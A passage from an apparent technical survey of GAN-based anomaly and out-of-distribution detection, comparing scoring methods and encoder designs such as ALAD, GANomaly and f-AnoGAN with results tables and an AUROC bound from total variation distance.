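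To support the claim about the outputs, Han and colleagues analyse the critic of a Wasserstein GAN. Earlier theory assumes that the critic trains on the full distribution of real data, but in practice it has only a finite set of training samples x₁, x₂ and so on. They prove that at any point x the generator can produce, the optimal critic has the form

$$D^*(x) = \max_i \left[ D^*(x_i) - \|x - x_i\| \right]$$

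The critic's output is highest at training samples and falls with distance from them. Suppose the data are single numbers and the generator can make any number from 0 to 12. There are two training samples, 0, where the critic's output is 5, and 10, where it is 4. To find the output at 8 with the formula, we subtract the distance to each training sample from the output at that sample, then take the larger result. This gives 5 − 8 = −3 for the sample at 0 and 4 − 2 = 2 for the sample at 10, so the output is 2.

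The generator never makes 40, so the formula does not apply there. The limit on steepness alone allows any output from −26 to 30, so the critic could rate 40 as more real than either training sample. Han and colleagues' theorem thus supports Goodfellow's remark. Han and colleagues expect low outputs for OOD inputs that resemble the generator's failures, such as shirts with asymmetrical sleeves, but the theorem guarantees nothing for inputs unlike anything the generator makes.

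The formula also predicts lower outputs for new normal images, because they lie at some distance from the training samples. Detection then depends on new normal images lying closer to the training samples than OOD images do. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to determine which distance measure a real discriminator uses.

Their plots only partly support the explanation. In a single GAN, the discriminator's features differed between training images and new normal images, which is a sign of overfitting. The features also did not separate new normal images from OOD ones. Both problems largely disappeared when they trained several generators and discriminators together. The clearest support for the explanation therefore comes from an ensemble, but most GAN detectors use a single GAN.

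#### When the reconstruction is good

The explanation assumes that the reconstruction loses whatever is unusual about the input. If the generator reproduces an OOD input exactly, then G(z) = x, the features are identical, and s_D is 0 whatever the discriminator has learned. If the match is close but not exact, the features may magnify the remaining difference, but that difference is small. Feature matching therefore shares the main weakness of the residual score, and adding the two scores does not remove it.

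The discriminator's raw output could still flag such an input, because it does not depend on the reconstruction. But the optimal discriminator is guaranteed to reject only the OOD images that the generator produces from random latent vectors during training. Training has little effect on the discriminator's output for an image whose latent vector a search can find but random sampling almost never picks.

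A reconstruction can also look normal and still be too close to an anomalous input for the anomaly to be detected. When Zenati and colleagues trained ALAD on the digit 3 from SVHN, it tended to turn other digits into 3s, as Han and colleagues' explanation predicts, but detection was poor. Zenati and colleagues suggest that a 3 is so similar to digits such as 2 and 5 that the reconstructions were still fairly close to the inputs.

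### Features against pixels

The most useful comparison comes from ALAD, because it computes several scores from the same trained model. ALAD uses an encoder instead of a search, and an extra discriminator that takes two images at once. This discriminator learns to tell an image paired with an exact copy of itself from an image paired with its reconstruction x′. The feature score is the distance between the activations for the two pairs:

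$$A(x) = \|f(x, x) - f(x, x')\|_1$$

Zenati and colleagues compared it with the same discriminator's output for the pair (x, x′) and with two pixel distances, L1 (the sum of absolute differences) and L2 (the straight-line distance). The image experiments were one-class tests.

| Score | CIFAR-10 (AUROC) | SVHN (AUROC) | KDD99 (F1) | Arrhythmia (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator output | 0.540 | 0.504 | 0.929 | 0.382 |
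| Discriminator features | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.950 | 0.515 |
| L1 distance | 0.607 | 0.578 | 0.919 | 0.473 |
| L2 distance | 0.601 | 0.583 | 0.939 | 0.467 |

On images, the discriminator's features clearly outperformed its output, which was at chance on SVHN and not far above it on CIFAR-10. But the features did no better than pixel distances. They tied with L1 on CIFAR-10 and scored slightly below both pixel distances on SVHN, by less than the spread of the results. All the scores were also weak, since even at 0.607 the detector ranks about 39% of pairs in the wrong order.

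This result weakens Zenati and colleagues' argument for using features. Pixel distance is unreliable, as they argued, because images with similar visual content can be far apart pixel by pixel, but the discriminator's features did not solve this problem on these two datasets. One possible reason is that this discriminator learns only to spot differences between an image and its reconstruction, which pixel subtraction already measures.

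The features helped more on tabular data, where the plain distances compare column values instead of pixels. KDD99 contains network connections, each described by 121 columns. About 80% are attacks, so experiments usually treat attacks as normal and ordinary traffic as the anomaly. The features raised F1 to 0.950, from 0.939 for the better plain distance. Their results also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.002, against 0.016 for L2 and 0.063 for L1. On Arrhythmia, a set of heart measurements, the gain over L1 was larger, from 0.473 to 0.515, but the dataset has only 452 records and the standard deviations are above 0.02.

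Feature matching does not always beat the discriminator's raw output on tabular data. *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection*, an earlier paper by Zenati and colleagues, combined a residual score with either the raw output or feature matching. Feature matching did better on MNIST. On the tabular dataset KDD99, their encoder-based detector had a mean F1 of 0.937 with the raw output and 0.906 with feature matching, though results varied a lot between runs.

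AnoGAN showed the opposite pattern on KDD99, with an F1 of 0.785 for the discriminator's output and a printed value of 0.887 for its features. The 0.887 must be a mistake, because F1 always lies between precision and recall, which were 0.879 and 0.830. The correct value is probably about 0.85, which still favours features.

#### How much weight to give the discriminator

Researchers have not settled on a weight for the discrimination score. Han and colleagues write the combined score as s_R + β s_D, so AnoGAN's λ of 0.1 corresponds to a β of about 0.11. For f-AnoGAN, they used β values of 1 on MNIST, 9 on CIFAR-10 and 39 on KDD99, which correspond to λ values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.975. Some of this variation may reflect the different sizes of the raw scores.

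Han and colleagues also varied β directly and found that detection improved as the discriminator's share of the score grew, with larger gains in ensembles than in single GANs. This is better evidence for feature matching than ALAD's image results. However, the two experiments used different discriminators and different tests, since Han and colleagues held out one class at a time. Anyone building such a detector should at least compare it with the residual score alone before assuming the discriminator helps.

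### DisCoPatch: a discriminator without reconstructions

If a discriminator detects only what resembles its negative examples, one solution is to choose better ones. *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It trains the discriminator with the help of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, then discards the VAE and scores images with the discriminator alone.

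The VAE gives the discriminator two kinds of fake image. Its reconstructions of real images tend to be blurry, and the images it generates from random vectors tend to have the wrong kind of fine detail. Learning to tell both from real images should make the discriminator sensitive to too little detail as well as too much. As the VAE learns to make its fakes more realistic, the discriminator has to detect smaller and smaller differences.

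The other main idea concerns batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales each feature using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of inputs. After training, networks normally use averages stored during training. DisCoPatch uses the statistics of the current batch instead, and makes sure that each batch comes from a single image:

1. Cut a number of random 64 × 64 patches, usually 64 of them, from a 256 × 256 image.
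2. Pass them through the discriminator together, normalising them with their own mean and standard deviation.
3. Average the scores of the patches to get the score of the image.

Caetano and colleagues hypothesise that real and fake images have different batch statistics, which a discriminator can learn to exploit. Mixing normal and OOD images in one batch would blur this difference. Exactly how the statistics help is less clear. Normalising a batch by its own mean removes any shift that affects all its patches equally, so the useful signal presumably lies in how the patches vary. Caetano and colleagues leave a layer-by-layer analysis to future work.

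DisCoPatch was trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and tested on three kinds of images. Near-OOD images are photographs of new classes, and far-OOD images include close-ups of textures. In the third kind, covariate shift, the content stays the same but the image changes, as in a blurred photograph of a horse. The table compares DisCoPatch with whichever of eight rival detectors had the highest AUROC on each test. The error rates are false-positive rates at a true-positive rate of 95%.

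| Test set | DisCoPatch AUROC | Best rival AUROC | DisCoPatch error rate | Rival's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 0.958 | 0.894 | 19.8% | 47.9% |
| NINCO (near) | 0.943 | 0.937 | 39.0% | 28.9% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 0.991 | 0.999 | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| DTD (far) | 0.964 | 0.980 | 18.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 0.944 | 0.977 | 29.7% | 10.8% |
| ImageNet-C (covariate) | 0.972 | 0.913 | 10.6% | 38.7% |

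DisCoPatch did best on covariate shift and SSB-hard. The paper's abstract gives its covariate-shift score as 0.955 instead of 0.972, but either would be the highest. On NINCO, it had a slightly higher AUROC than the closest competing detector but a clearly worse error rate. On all three far-OOD sets, it did worse than the best competing detector. It is small, at 25 MB, and about ten times faster than the two large detectors that beat it on far-OOD inputs overall.

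The lead on covariate shift fits Goodfellow's remark, because blurry reconstructions are good substitutes for blurred photographs. Covariate shift is also a test that suits DisCoPatch better than its rivals, which mostly take their scores from image classifiers. A good classifier should still recognise a blurred horse as a horse, so its features may change little.

The near-OOD results are more surprising, because nothing in the training represents new classes. A 64 × 64 patch often shows only part of an object, so the discriminator may be responding more to texture and image quality than to class. This would still help detect OOD images that also differ in texture or quality, but it is close to the reliance on low-level statistics that Ahmed and Courville objected to in OOD tests.

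## Replacing the search with an encoder

AnoGAN's search runs the generator hundreds of times for every input. An encoder E instead maps an input x to a latent vector E(x) in a single pass, and the generator then runs once to produce the reconstruction G(E(x)).

The main motive for using an encoder was speed. In *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection*, which introduced the detector usually called EGBAD, Zenati and colleagues timed both approaches on the same type of graphics card. With feature matching, AnoGAN took 7.26 seconds per batch of MNIST images and EGBAD took 9.4 milliseconds. If a batch holds 100 images, as it did in training, the 19,600 images of a leave-one-out test would take AnoGAN about 24 minutes and EGBAD less than 2 seconds. The gap can be smaller on other data. ALAD, their later detector, was about 1,000 times faster than AnoGAN on CIFAR-10 but only about 30 times faster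 on the small Arrhythmia dataset.

An encoder also removes the luck of the starting point, because it gives the same input the same latent vector every time.

### Four designs

The best-known detectors with encoders differ in when the encoder trains and in what they score.

| Detector | Networks that train together | Trained afterwards | What the score compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGBAD | Generator, encoder, discriminator | None | Input and reconstruction, by pixels plus a discriminator term |
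| f-AnoGAN | Generator, discriminator | Encoder | Input and reconstruction, by pixels and features |
| ALAD | Generator, encoder, three discriminators | None | Input and reconstruction, by features |
| GANomaly | Two encoders, decoder, discriminator | None | Latent codes of the input and the reconstruction |

#### EGBAD

EGBAD builds on the bidirectional GAN (BiGAN), in which the discriminator receives an image and a latent vector together. A real image x comes with the encoder's vector E(x), and a generated image G(z) comes with the vector z that produced it:

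$$\min_{G,E} \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x, E(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z), z))]$$

At the ideal solution, the real and generated pairs have the same distribution. Every generated pair consists of a latent vector and the image G produces from it, so the real pairs must too, which means G(E(x)) = x. The encoder learns to invert the generator even though training never directly compares an image with its reconstruction.

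The anomaly score has the same two parts as AnoGAN's:

$$A(x) = 0.9\, \|x - G(E(x))\|_1 + 0.1\, L_D(x)$$

L_D is either the raw-output score −log D(x, E(x)) or the feature-matching distance ‖f(x, E(x)) − f(G(E(x)), E(x))‖₁. Both pairs in the feature-matching distance contain the same latent vector, so any difference in the features comes from the images. EGBAD is faster than AnoGAN and also outperformed it on MNIST.

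#### f-AnoGAN

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2019), in *f-AnoGAN*, kept the two stages of AnoGAN but replaced the second one. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on normal images, froze the generator and discriminator, and then trained an encoder on normal images to minimise

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{n}\|x - G(E(x))\|^2 + \frac{\kappa}{n_d}\|f(x) - f(G(E(x)))\|^2$$

Here n is the number of pixels, n_d is the number of discriminator features, and κ sets the weight of the features. The same expression then serves as the anomaly score A(x). Because it averages the errors instead of summing them, κ depends less on image size than AnoGAN's λ does.

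*Unsupervised Detection of Lung Nodules in Chest Radiography Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) tried three losses for training the encoder on chest X-rays. The first is the one above, and the second uses only pixels. The third starts from a sampled latent vector z instead of an image, generates G(z), and penalises the distance between z and E(G(z)). With this third loss, the encoder's correct output is known, but the encoder trains only on generated images and may do worse on real ones.

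Training the encoder afterwards works with any GAN that is already trained. It leaves the generator unchanged, so the generator cannot get worse, but it cannot adapt to the encoder either. The encoder may also output vectors unlike those the generator was trained on. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, which also trains its encoder last, reduces this risk with a batch normalisation layer that gives the encoder's outputs a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, matching the Gaussian used in training.

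f-AnoGAN remains in use as a point of comparison, for example in *AutoQC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for quality control in microscopy.

#### ALAD

EGBAD's guarantee that G(E(x)) = x holds only at the ideal solution, which real training may not reach. Zenati and colleagues designed ALAD to bring the reconstruction back towards the input. It keeps EGBAD's discriminator for images and latent vectors and adds two more:

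- D_xx, the discriminator for pairs of images that supplies ALAD's feature score, pushes the reconstruction G(E(x)) towards x.
- D_zz learns to tell (z, z) from (z, E(G(z))), which does the same for latent vectors.

ALAD also uses spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change. The additions had mixed effects. Adding both D_zz and spectral normalisation to a version that already had D_xx raised the mean AUROC from 0.519 to 0.575 on SVHN and from 0.570 to 0.607 on CIFAR-10. But adding D_zz alone lowered the CIFAR-10 result to 0.536, and on KDD99 the simpler version did slightly better than the full one, with an F1 of 0.955 against 0.950. The experiment did not test removing D_xx, the part that directly addresses bad reconstructions of images.

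#### GANomaly

Akcay and colleagues moved the encoder inside the generator. GANomaly's generator does not start from a random vector. Its encoder G_E compresses the image x to a code z, and its decoder G_D turns the code back into an image x̂. A separate encoder E then compresses x̂ to a second code. All the networks train together, and the generator minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{adv} + 50\, L_{con} + L_{enc}$$

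L_adv compares the discriminator's features for real and reconstructed images, L_con is the pixel distance ‖x − x̂‖₁, and L_enc is the distance between the two codes. Only that last distance serves as the anomaly score:

$$A(x) = \|G_E(x) - E(\hat{x})\|_1$$

The idea is that G_E can encode an abnormal object, such as a gun in a bag, but G_D cannot reconstruct it. The gun is then missing from x̂ and therefore from the second code, which ends up far from the first.

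On the UK government's firearm images, GANomaly's area under the curve was 0.882, compared with 0.712 for EGBAD and 0.703 for AnoGAN. GANomaly took about 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 8.9 for EGBAD. Akcay and colleagues rescale the scores to the range 0 to 1 using the lowest and highest values in the test set. This does not change the ranking, but a working checkpoint would need a fixed scale because it would not know the lowest and highest scores in advance.

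GANomaly differs from AnoGAN more than the other three designs do. Its decoder never trains on random latent vectors, so the theory that p_G approaches p_data does not apply to it in the same way. GANomaly mostly learns to reproduce its input, because the pixel distance has a weight of 50.

### When the encoder misses

An encoder, like a search, can miss the closest image the generator can make. The residual score is then

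$$\|x - G(E(x))\| = d(x) + e(x)$$

where d(x) is the distance to that closest image and e(x) is the encoder error, the extra distance that results from a poor choice of latent vector.

A small encoder error can give a normal input the same score as an OOD one. The toy generator from the discussion of the search turns a number z between −1 and 1 into a point on a circle of radius 1, at an angle of 150° × z. Suppose a normal input corresponds to z = 0.4 but the encoder outputs 0.6. The reconstruction is then 30° around the circle from the input, at a distance of 0.52. An OOD input on the circle, in the middle of the gap, is also 0.52 from the nearest point the generator can make. If the encoder finds that point, the two inputs get the same score, although d(x) is 0 for the normal one.

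For OOD inputs, however, encoder error helps detection. Training on normal images doesn't teach an encoder to find a good latent vector for other images, even if one exists. This would explain why refining the encoder's latent vector with a search has sometimes made detection slightly worse. The encoder's errors need to be small only on new normal inputs, including unusual ones.

*Unsupervised Learning of Anomaly Detection from Contaminated Image Data* (Berg, Ahlberg and Felsberg, 2019) argues that training the encoder together with the generator helps. The tests used microscope images, with living cells as normal and debris as anomalous. In two-dimensional maps of the latent vectors, AnoGAN's search left normal and anomalous images mixed together. f-AnoGAN's encoder separated them somewhat, and the jointly trained encoder separated them more clearly. When up to 2% of the training images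 were anomalies, the separation remained clear with joint training but got worse with f-AnoGAN. The jointly trained detector and f-AnoGAN also used different generators and latent spaces of different sizes, so joint training may not account for the whole difference.

Their detector also uses the length of the latent vector as evidence, because anomalous images tended to get shorter vectors than normal images did. The score gives 95% of the weight to vector length and 5% to the residual, so it depends much less on a good reconstruction. This scoring did not work for f-AnoGAN, whose vectors did not tend to be shorter for anomalous images.

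A better encoder cannot make up for a poor generator, because no latent vector will give a good reconstruction of an image the generator cannot produce. When Berg and colleagues trained f-AnoGAN on the 5,000 car images in CIFAR-10, its generator did not produce convincing cars, and training for ten times as long did not improve detection.

### Cats rebuilt as airplanes

Encoder errors can be much larger than a slightly wrong angle. Suppose the normal data is half cats and half airplanes, and a detector rebuilds every cat as an airplane and every airplane as a cat. The reconstructions are still half cats and half airplanes, so a discriminator that takes one image at a time and compares only the two distributions cannot detect that every reconstruction is wrong.

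Somepalli, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Adversarial Mirrored AutoEncoders*, suspect that this is why such models reconstruct varied datasets like CIFAR-10 poorly. Their detector, AMA, uses a Wasserstein critic that receives pairs of images:

$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[D(x, x) - D(x, \hat{x})\right], \qquad \hat{x} = G(E(x))$$

The pairs (x, x) never combine a cat with an airplane, so the critic can now penalise the swap. Somepalli and colleagues prove that if the two distributions of pairs are identical, then x = G(E(x)). ALAD's D_xx already makes the same comparison with an ordinary GAN loss, so AMA's novelty is more in the Wasserstein version and its other parts.

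One of those parts trains the critic against "synthetic negatives", images that the generator makes from unusual latent vectors. AMA uses vectors slightly shorter or longer than √d, the typical length of a vector of d standard Gaussian numbers. Another part mixes the latent vectors of three normal images and trains the generator to make the result look real.

Removing the pairs did the most damage in their tests, which treated one whole dataset as normal and another as OOD:

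| Normal data / OOD data | Full AMA (AUROC) | Without paired images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.987 | 0.653 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.958 | 0.800 |
| CIFAR-10 / ImageNet | 0.911 | 0.526 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.503 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.551 | 0.510 |

This is strong evidence that matching distributions alone is not enough, though the full system still did barely better than chance on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. Somepalli and colleagues also used about 50 anomalies to choose the best model, so the detector still depended on some OOD examples.

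The usual score was still unreliable with better reconstructions. With CIFAR-10 as normal and SVHN as OOD, ALAD's feature distance, computed on AMA, had an AUROC of 0.442, because SVHN's house numbers mostly got lower scores than unseen CIFAR-10 images. AMA therefore fits a Gaussian to the scores of the training images and flags any input whose score is unlikely under it. If training scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an input that scores 4 is as suspicious as one that scores 16. This change alone raised the AUROC to 0.958. It works only if OOD scores are unusually low or high compared with normal ones.

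### Copying the input

A network trained to reproduce its input may learn to do so for inputs of any kind. The encoder then finds a good code for an OOD image, the decoder reconstructs it accurately, and the residual is low. Akcay and colleagues acknowledge that GANomaly reproduced the digit 2 from MNIST even when they held it out of training. They attribute this to the simplicity of MNIST, which let the model learn enough from the other digits to reproduce the 2s.

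They add that the distance between the two codes still detected the anomalies. They originally explained detection by saying that the decoder leaves out whatever is abnormal, but that cannot be the reason if the copy is good. A possible reason is that G_E and E are separate networks with separate weights. If x̂ is identical to x, the score is ‖G_E(x) − E(x)‖₁, the distance between the two encoders' codes for the same image. The encoders were trained to produce matching codes only for normal images, so their codes may differ for others.

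A larger code makes it easier for the network to copy any image, including abnormal ones, but a very small code loses details of normal images. In GANomaly's test with the digit 2, a code of 100 numbers worked best for images of 1,024 pixels.

A successor, Skip-GANomaly, adds direct connections between the encoder and the decoder, which let details bypass the code. Somepalli and colleagues noticed that the published evaluation of Skip-GANomaly had left batch normalisation in training mode, so each image's score depended on the other test images in its batch. With this corrected, Skip-GANomaly's mean AUROC in the one-class test on MNIST was only 0.531, compared with 0.828 for ALAD. Copying through the direct connections would produce such a low score, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

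#### Steering reconstructions towards normal data

Dehghanian, Saravani and colleagues (2023) object in *Spot The Odd One Out* that earlier detectors rely on reconstructing anomalies badly but do nothing to ensure that they do. Their detector, RCALAD, extends ALAD.

It adds a discriminator, D_xxzz, that takes two images and two latent vectors. The discriminator is trained to distinguish (x, x, E(x), E(x)) from (x, x̂, E(x), E(x̂)), where x̂ is the reconstruction G(E(x)). ALAD checks images and latent vectors separately, whereas D_xxzz can also detect when an image and a latent vector do not match. For images, the anomaly score is the distance between the discriminator's features for these two inputs.

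RCALAD also trains on random noise as a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs. For each noise input, the encoder is trained to produce a latent vector that the discriminator for images and latent vectors will classify as belonging to real data. This is meant to teach the encoder to map anything unfamiliar to the part of the latent space that produces normal images. The reconstruction of an OOD input should then look normal, and so very different from the input. In one example, with cars as the normal class, RCALAD reconstructed a dog as a car. This swap helps detection because the dog is OOD, whereas the swap of cats and airplanes was an error because both were normal.

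Yang, Soltani Bozchalooi and Darve (2020), in *Regularized Cycle Consistent Generative Adversarial Network for Anomaly Detection*, had earlier used a similar "penalty distribution" for the same reason. Dehghanian and colleagues measured what each of their own additions contributed:

| Version | CIFAR-10 (AUROC) | SVHN (AUROC) | KDD99 (F1) | Arrhythmia (F1) | Thyroid (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
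| ALAD | 0.593 | 0.573 | 0.950 | 0.515 | 0.222 |
| With D_xxzz | 0.634 | 0.576 | 0.958 | 0.575 | 0.523 |
| With noise | 0.642 | 0.568 | 0.949 | 0.555 | 0.443 |
| With both (RCALAD) | 0.657 | 0.577 | 0.954 | 0.606 | 0.526 |

RCALAD beat ALAD on all five datasets, but only barely on SVHN and KDD99. Its gain on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.064 to 0.050 when measured against the 0.607 that Zenati and colleagues originally reported for ALAD.

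Adding noise helped less than the main idea might suggest. With D_xxzz already in place, it raised the CIFAR-10 result by 0.023 and the Arrhythmia result by 0.031, made almost no difference on SVHN and Thyroid, and slightly lowered the KDD99 result. A likely limitation is that random noise looks nothing like a real OOD image, so an encoder can learn to send noise to the normal region without learning to do the same with a photograph of a dog.

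The SVHN comparison was not statistically significant with three runs per class (p = 0.12). Dehghanian and colleagues then ran ten per class and got p = 0.03. Adding runs after a non-significant result makes a low p-value easier to get, and an AUROC of 0.577 is weak in any case.

### Encoder error or generator error?

When a normal input gets a high residual, the remedy depends on the cause. If the encoder missed, it needs more training or a different loss. If the generator cannot make the image, work on the encoder is wasted. A latent search can distinguish the two:

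1. Compute the residual ‖x − G(E(x))‖ from the encoder's answer.
2. Freeze all the networks and start a latent search at E(x), minimising the residual alone.
3. Keep the latent vector within the range used in training, and record the lowest residual found.
4. If it has hardly fallen, repeat the search from several random starting points.

In the toy example, the search moves the normal input's latent number from 0.6 to 0.4, and the residual falls from 0.52 to 0. For the OOD input in the gap, the encoder's best output is an end of the range, such as z = 1. The residual stays at 0.52 because the search is not allowed to go past that end.

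A large fall in reconstruction error shows that the encoder gave a poor latent code, because the generator can produce a closer image. If the error falls only slightly, this suggests that the generator can't reproduce the image well, but only if random restarts also fail to find a closer match.

A simpler check is to encode generated images, which Webster and colleagues used as a control for the search. Any residual is then encoder error. But an encoder trained only on real images may reconstruct generated ones slightly less accurately, so this check should supplement the search on real images.

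If OOD inputs are available, running the test on them too shows whether a short search is worth keeping in the finished detector. The test suits EGBAD, f-AnoGAN and ALAD better than GANomaly, because GANomaly has no fixed latent distribution to define the permitted range and does not use the residual as its score.

In a related experiment, Wijayasiri, Bacarreza and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Assisted Generative Anomaly Detection*, built a malware detector that turns program files into images and trains only on harmless ones. Its encoder outputs seven vectors, one for each stage of the generator. After training, they froze the detector and adjusted these vectors in small steps, using either a greedy search or a learned policy. The steps aimed to move each file's vectors towards the region typical of harmless files, not only to find a closer reconstruction. They also used the number of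 steps needed as a sign of an anomaly.

They compared models trained with Gaussian latent vectors and models trained with vectors sampled from a quantum processor. Over ten random seeds, the quantum version gained the most from refining the encoder's answer, but its final accuracy was similar to the refined Gaussian version's. The benefit of refinement can therefore vary with the latent space even when the generator and encoder have the same design.

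## Foreign classes that look like normal ones

A foreign input can escape detection even when the encoder and generator both work as intended. If its class looks enough like a normal one, a good picture of the normal class is also a passable copy of the input, so the score stays low. Zenati and colleagues found this when they examined the tasks on which ALAD did badly.

With the SVHN digit 3 as the normal class, ALAD rebuilt 2s and 5s as 3s that stayed close to the originals, because a 3 shares most of its upper half with a 2 and most of its lower half with a 5. With CIFAR-10 automobiles as the normal class, it rebuilt trucks and ships as cars that were also fairly close to the originals. In a 32 × 32 picture, a car and a ship are both often a long shape across the middle with something paler above it, so a generated car of the right colour in the right place probably matches most of the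 ship's pixels. ALAD reconstructed real 3s and real cars reasonably well, so a broken generator did not cause these failures.

GANomaly and ALAD failed for different reasons. GANomaly copied the digit 2 because its decoder could generate images of foreign classes. ALAD generated only normal-looking images, but the closest of these was similar enough to the foreign image for it to pass as normal. Keeping the generator closer to normal data would therefore help GANomaly but not ALAD.

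When Han and colleagues plotted the latent vectors that an encoder produced, those of normal and abnormal images were mixed together. The encoder maps foreign inputs into the normal region, so detection depends on how much the normal-looking image generated from the latent vector differs from the input. For a foreign class that resembles the normal one, the difference is small.

Zenati and colleagues give a few rows of example images as evidence and suggest visual similarity as a possible explanation. Results for individual classes allow a rough check.

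### Which classes score worst

ALAD's AUROC averaged 0.607 on CIFAR-10 (standard deviation 0.120) and 0.575 on SVHN (standard deviation 0.027). The six detectors compared on CIFAR-10 averaged between 0.584 and 0.607, so the choice of normal class mattered far more than the choice of detector.

*Anomaly Detection with Adversarial Dual Autoencoders* (Vu, Ueta and colleagues, 2019) lists leave-one-out results for EGBAD and GANomaly for each class. The tables below add f-AnoGAN's results from Han and colleagues. The last two rows of each table are calculated from the values above them.

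| Held-out digit (MNIST) | EGBAD | GANomaly | f-AnoGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.775 | 0.880 | 0.895 |
| 1 | 0.290 | 0.650 | 0.699 |
| 2 | 0.670 | 0.940 | 0.863 |
| 3 | 0.520 | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| 4 | 0.450 | 0.870 | 0.781 |
| 5 | 0.430 | 0.840 | 0.761 |
| 6 | 0.570 | 0.830 | 0.896 |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.660 | 0.702 |
| 8 | 0.545 | 0.830 | 0.889 |
| 9 | 0.345 | 0.520 | 0.630 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
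| Standard deviation | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The EGBAD column is almost certainly AUPRC, although Vu and colleagues label it AUC. Zenati and colleagues published their MNIST results only as a chart of AUPRC, and every value in the column is a multiple of 0.005, as if someone had read it off a chart. If the column is AUPRC, chance is about 0.36 rather than 0.5, so EGBAD's average looks better, but the digits 1 and 9 are still below chance.

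All three detectors do worst on the digits 1, 7 and 9. The 9 looks like a 4 with its top closed, but this resemblance doesn't seem enough to explain why the 9 is hard. If it were, the 4 should be hard too, because the generator is trained on 9s when 4s are held out, yet GANomaly's result for the 4 is among its best.

Resemblance to normal digits explains the result for the 1 even less well. A digit that looked just like a typical normal one would score at chance, but EGBAD scored well below chance on the 1. A more likely reason is that a 1 is a single stroke, which leaves little room for reconstruction error. Han and colleagues' ensemble of three generators and three discriminators supports explaining the two digits separately, because it raised f-AnoGAN's result from 0.699 to 0.943 for the 1 but only from 0.630 to 0.681 for the 9.

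| Held-out class (CIFAR-10) | EGBAD | GANomaly | f-AnoGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 0.577 | 0.625 | 0.688 |
| Car | 0.514 | 0.629 | 0.778 |
| Bird | 0.383 | 0.505 | 0.427 |
| Cat | 0.448 | 0.577 | 0.541 |
| Deer | 0.374 | 0.593 | 0.442 |
| Dog | 0.481 | 0.633 | 0.601 |
| Frog | 0.353 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
| Horse | 0.526 | 0.601 | 0.628 |
| Ship | 0.413 | 0.622 | 0.637 |
| Truck | 0.555 | 0.614 | 0.781 |
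| Average | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Akcay and colleagues blame GANomaly's weak CIFAR-10 results on pairs of similar classes: plane and bird, cat and dog, horse and deer, car and truck. When one class in a pair is held out, the other is in the training set. If they are right, frogs and ships, which have no partner, should be the easiest to detect. GANomaly does detect them slightly better, averaging 0.64 against 0.60 for the other eight classes. But f-AnoGAN averages 0.61 on both groups, and EGBAD does worse on frogs and ships, averaging 0.38 against 0.48. f-AnoGAN also does best on cars and trucks, which are as similar as any pair in CIFAR-10.

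f-AnoGAN could get that last result without being able to tell a truck from a car. A leave-one-out AUROC compares the held-out trucks with all nine normal classes, and only one normal image in nine shows a car. If trucks are harder to reconstruct than frogs and birds, they will score higher than most normal images, however they compare with cars. Measuring how much similarity matters requires results for individual pairs of classes, which these papers do not report.

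The numbers are also rough. Han and colleagues also reprint GANomaly's results, but they give 0.653 for the digit 8 and 0.710 for ships, where Vu and colleagues give 0.830 and 0.622. One version of the GANomaly paper describes its measure as the area under the precision-recall curve. Chance on CIFAR-10 would then be about 0.36, and EGBAD's 0.46 would be better than guessing instead of worse. When Di Mattia and colleagues reran EGBAD, their results improved a lot once they followed details of the original code, such as leaving out one activation function. A gap of 0.05 between two classes in these tables therefore means little. The low results for 9s and birds are harder to dismiss because they recur across detectors.

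### When the distributions overlap

A detector can miss a foreign class that looks like a normal one for two reasons, which need different remedies. The two distributions may overlap, so that some inputs could have come from either class. Or the classes may be perfectly separable, but the score does not reflect the difference.

Overlap sets a limit that no detector can beat. The total variation distance T between two distributions is the largest possible difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The inputs that a detector flags at a given threshold form one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most T. On a plot of detection rate against false-alarm rate, the curve must stay below a line that runs T above the diagonal, and it cannot go above 1. The area under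 that limit gives

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-T)^2}{2}$$

Suppose each input is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1 for normal inputs and between 0.5 and 1.5 for OOD inputs. Half of each distribution lies in the overlap from 0.5 to 1, so T = 0.5 and the limit is 0.875. Counting pairs gives the same answer. When a normal input is paired with an OOD input, the best detector has to guess only if both fall in the overlap, which happens for a quarter of pairs. Half of those guesses are wrong, so it ranks 1/8 of all pairs in the wrong order.

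*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) applies the same formula, written as 1/2 + T − T²/2, to telling machine-written text from human writing, and treats it as the AUROC of the best possible detector. In general, the formula gives only an upper bound. For two bell curves of equal width with T = 0.5, it gives 0.875, but the best achievable AUROC is 0.83. *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* (2021) quotes a result of the same form, which it credits to Shapiro, as an upper bound.

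#### What normal data alone can teach

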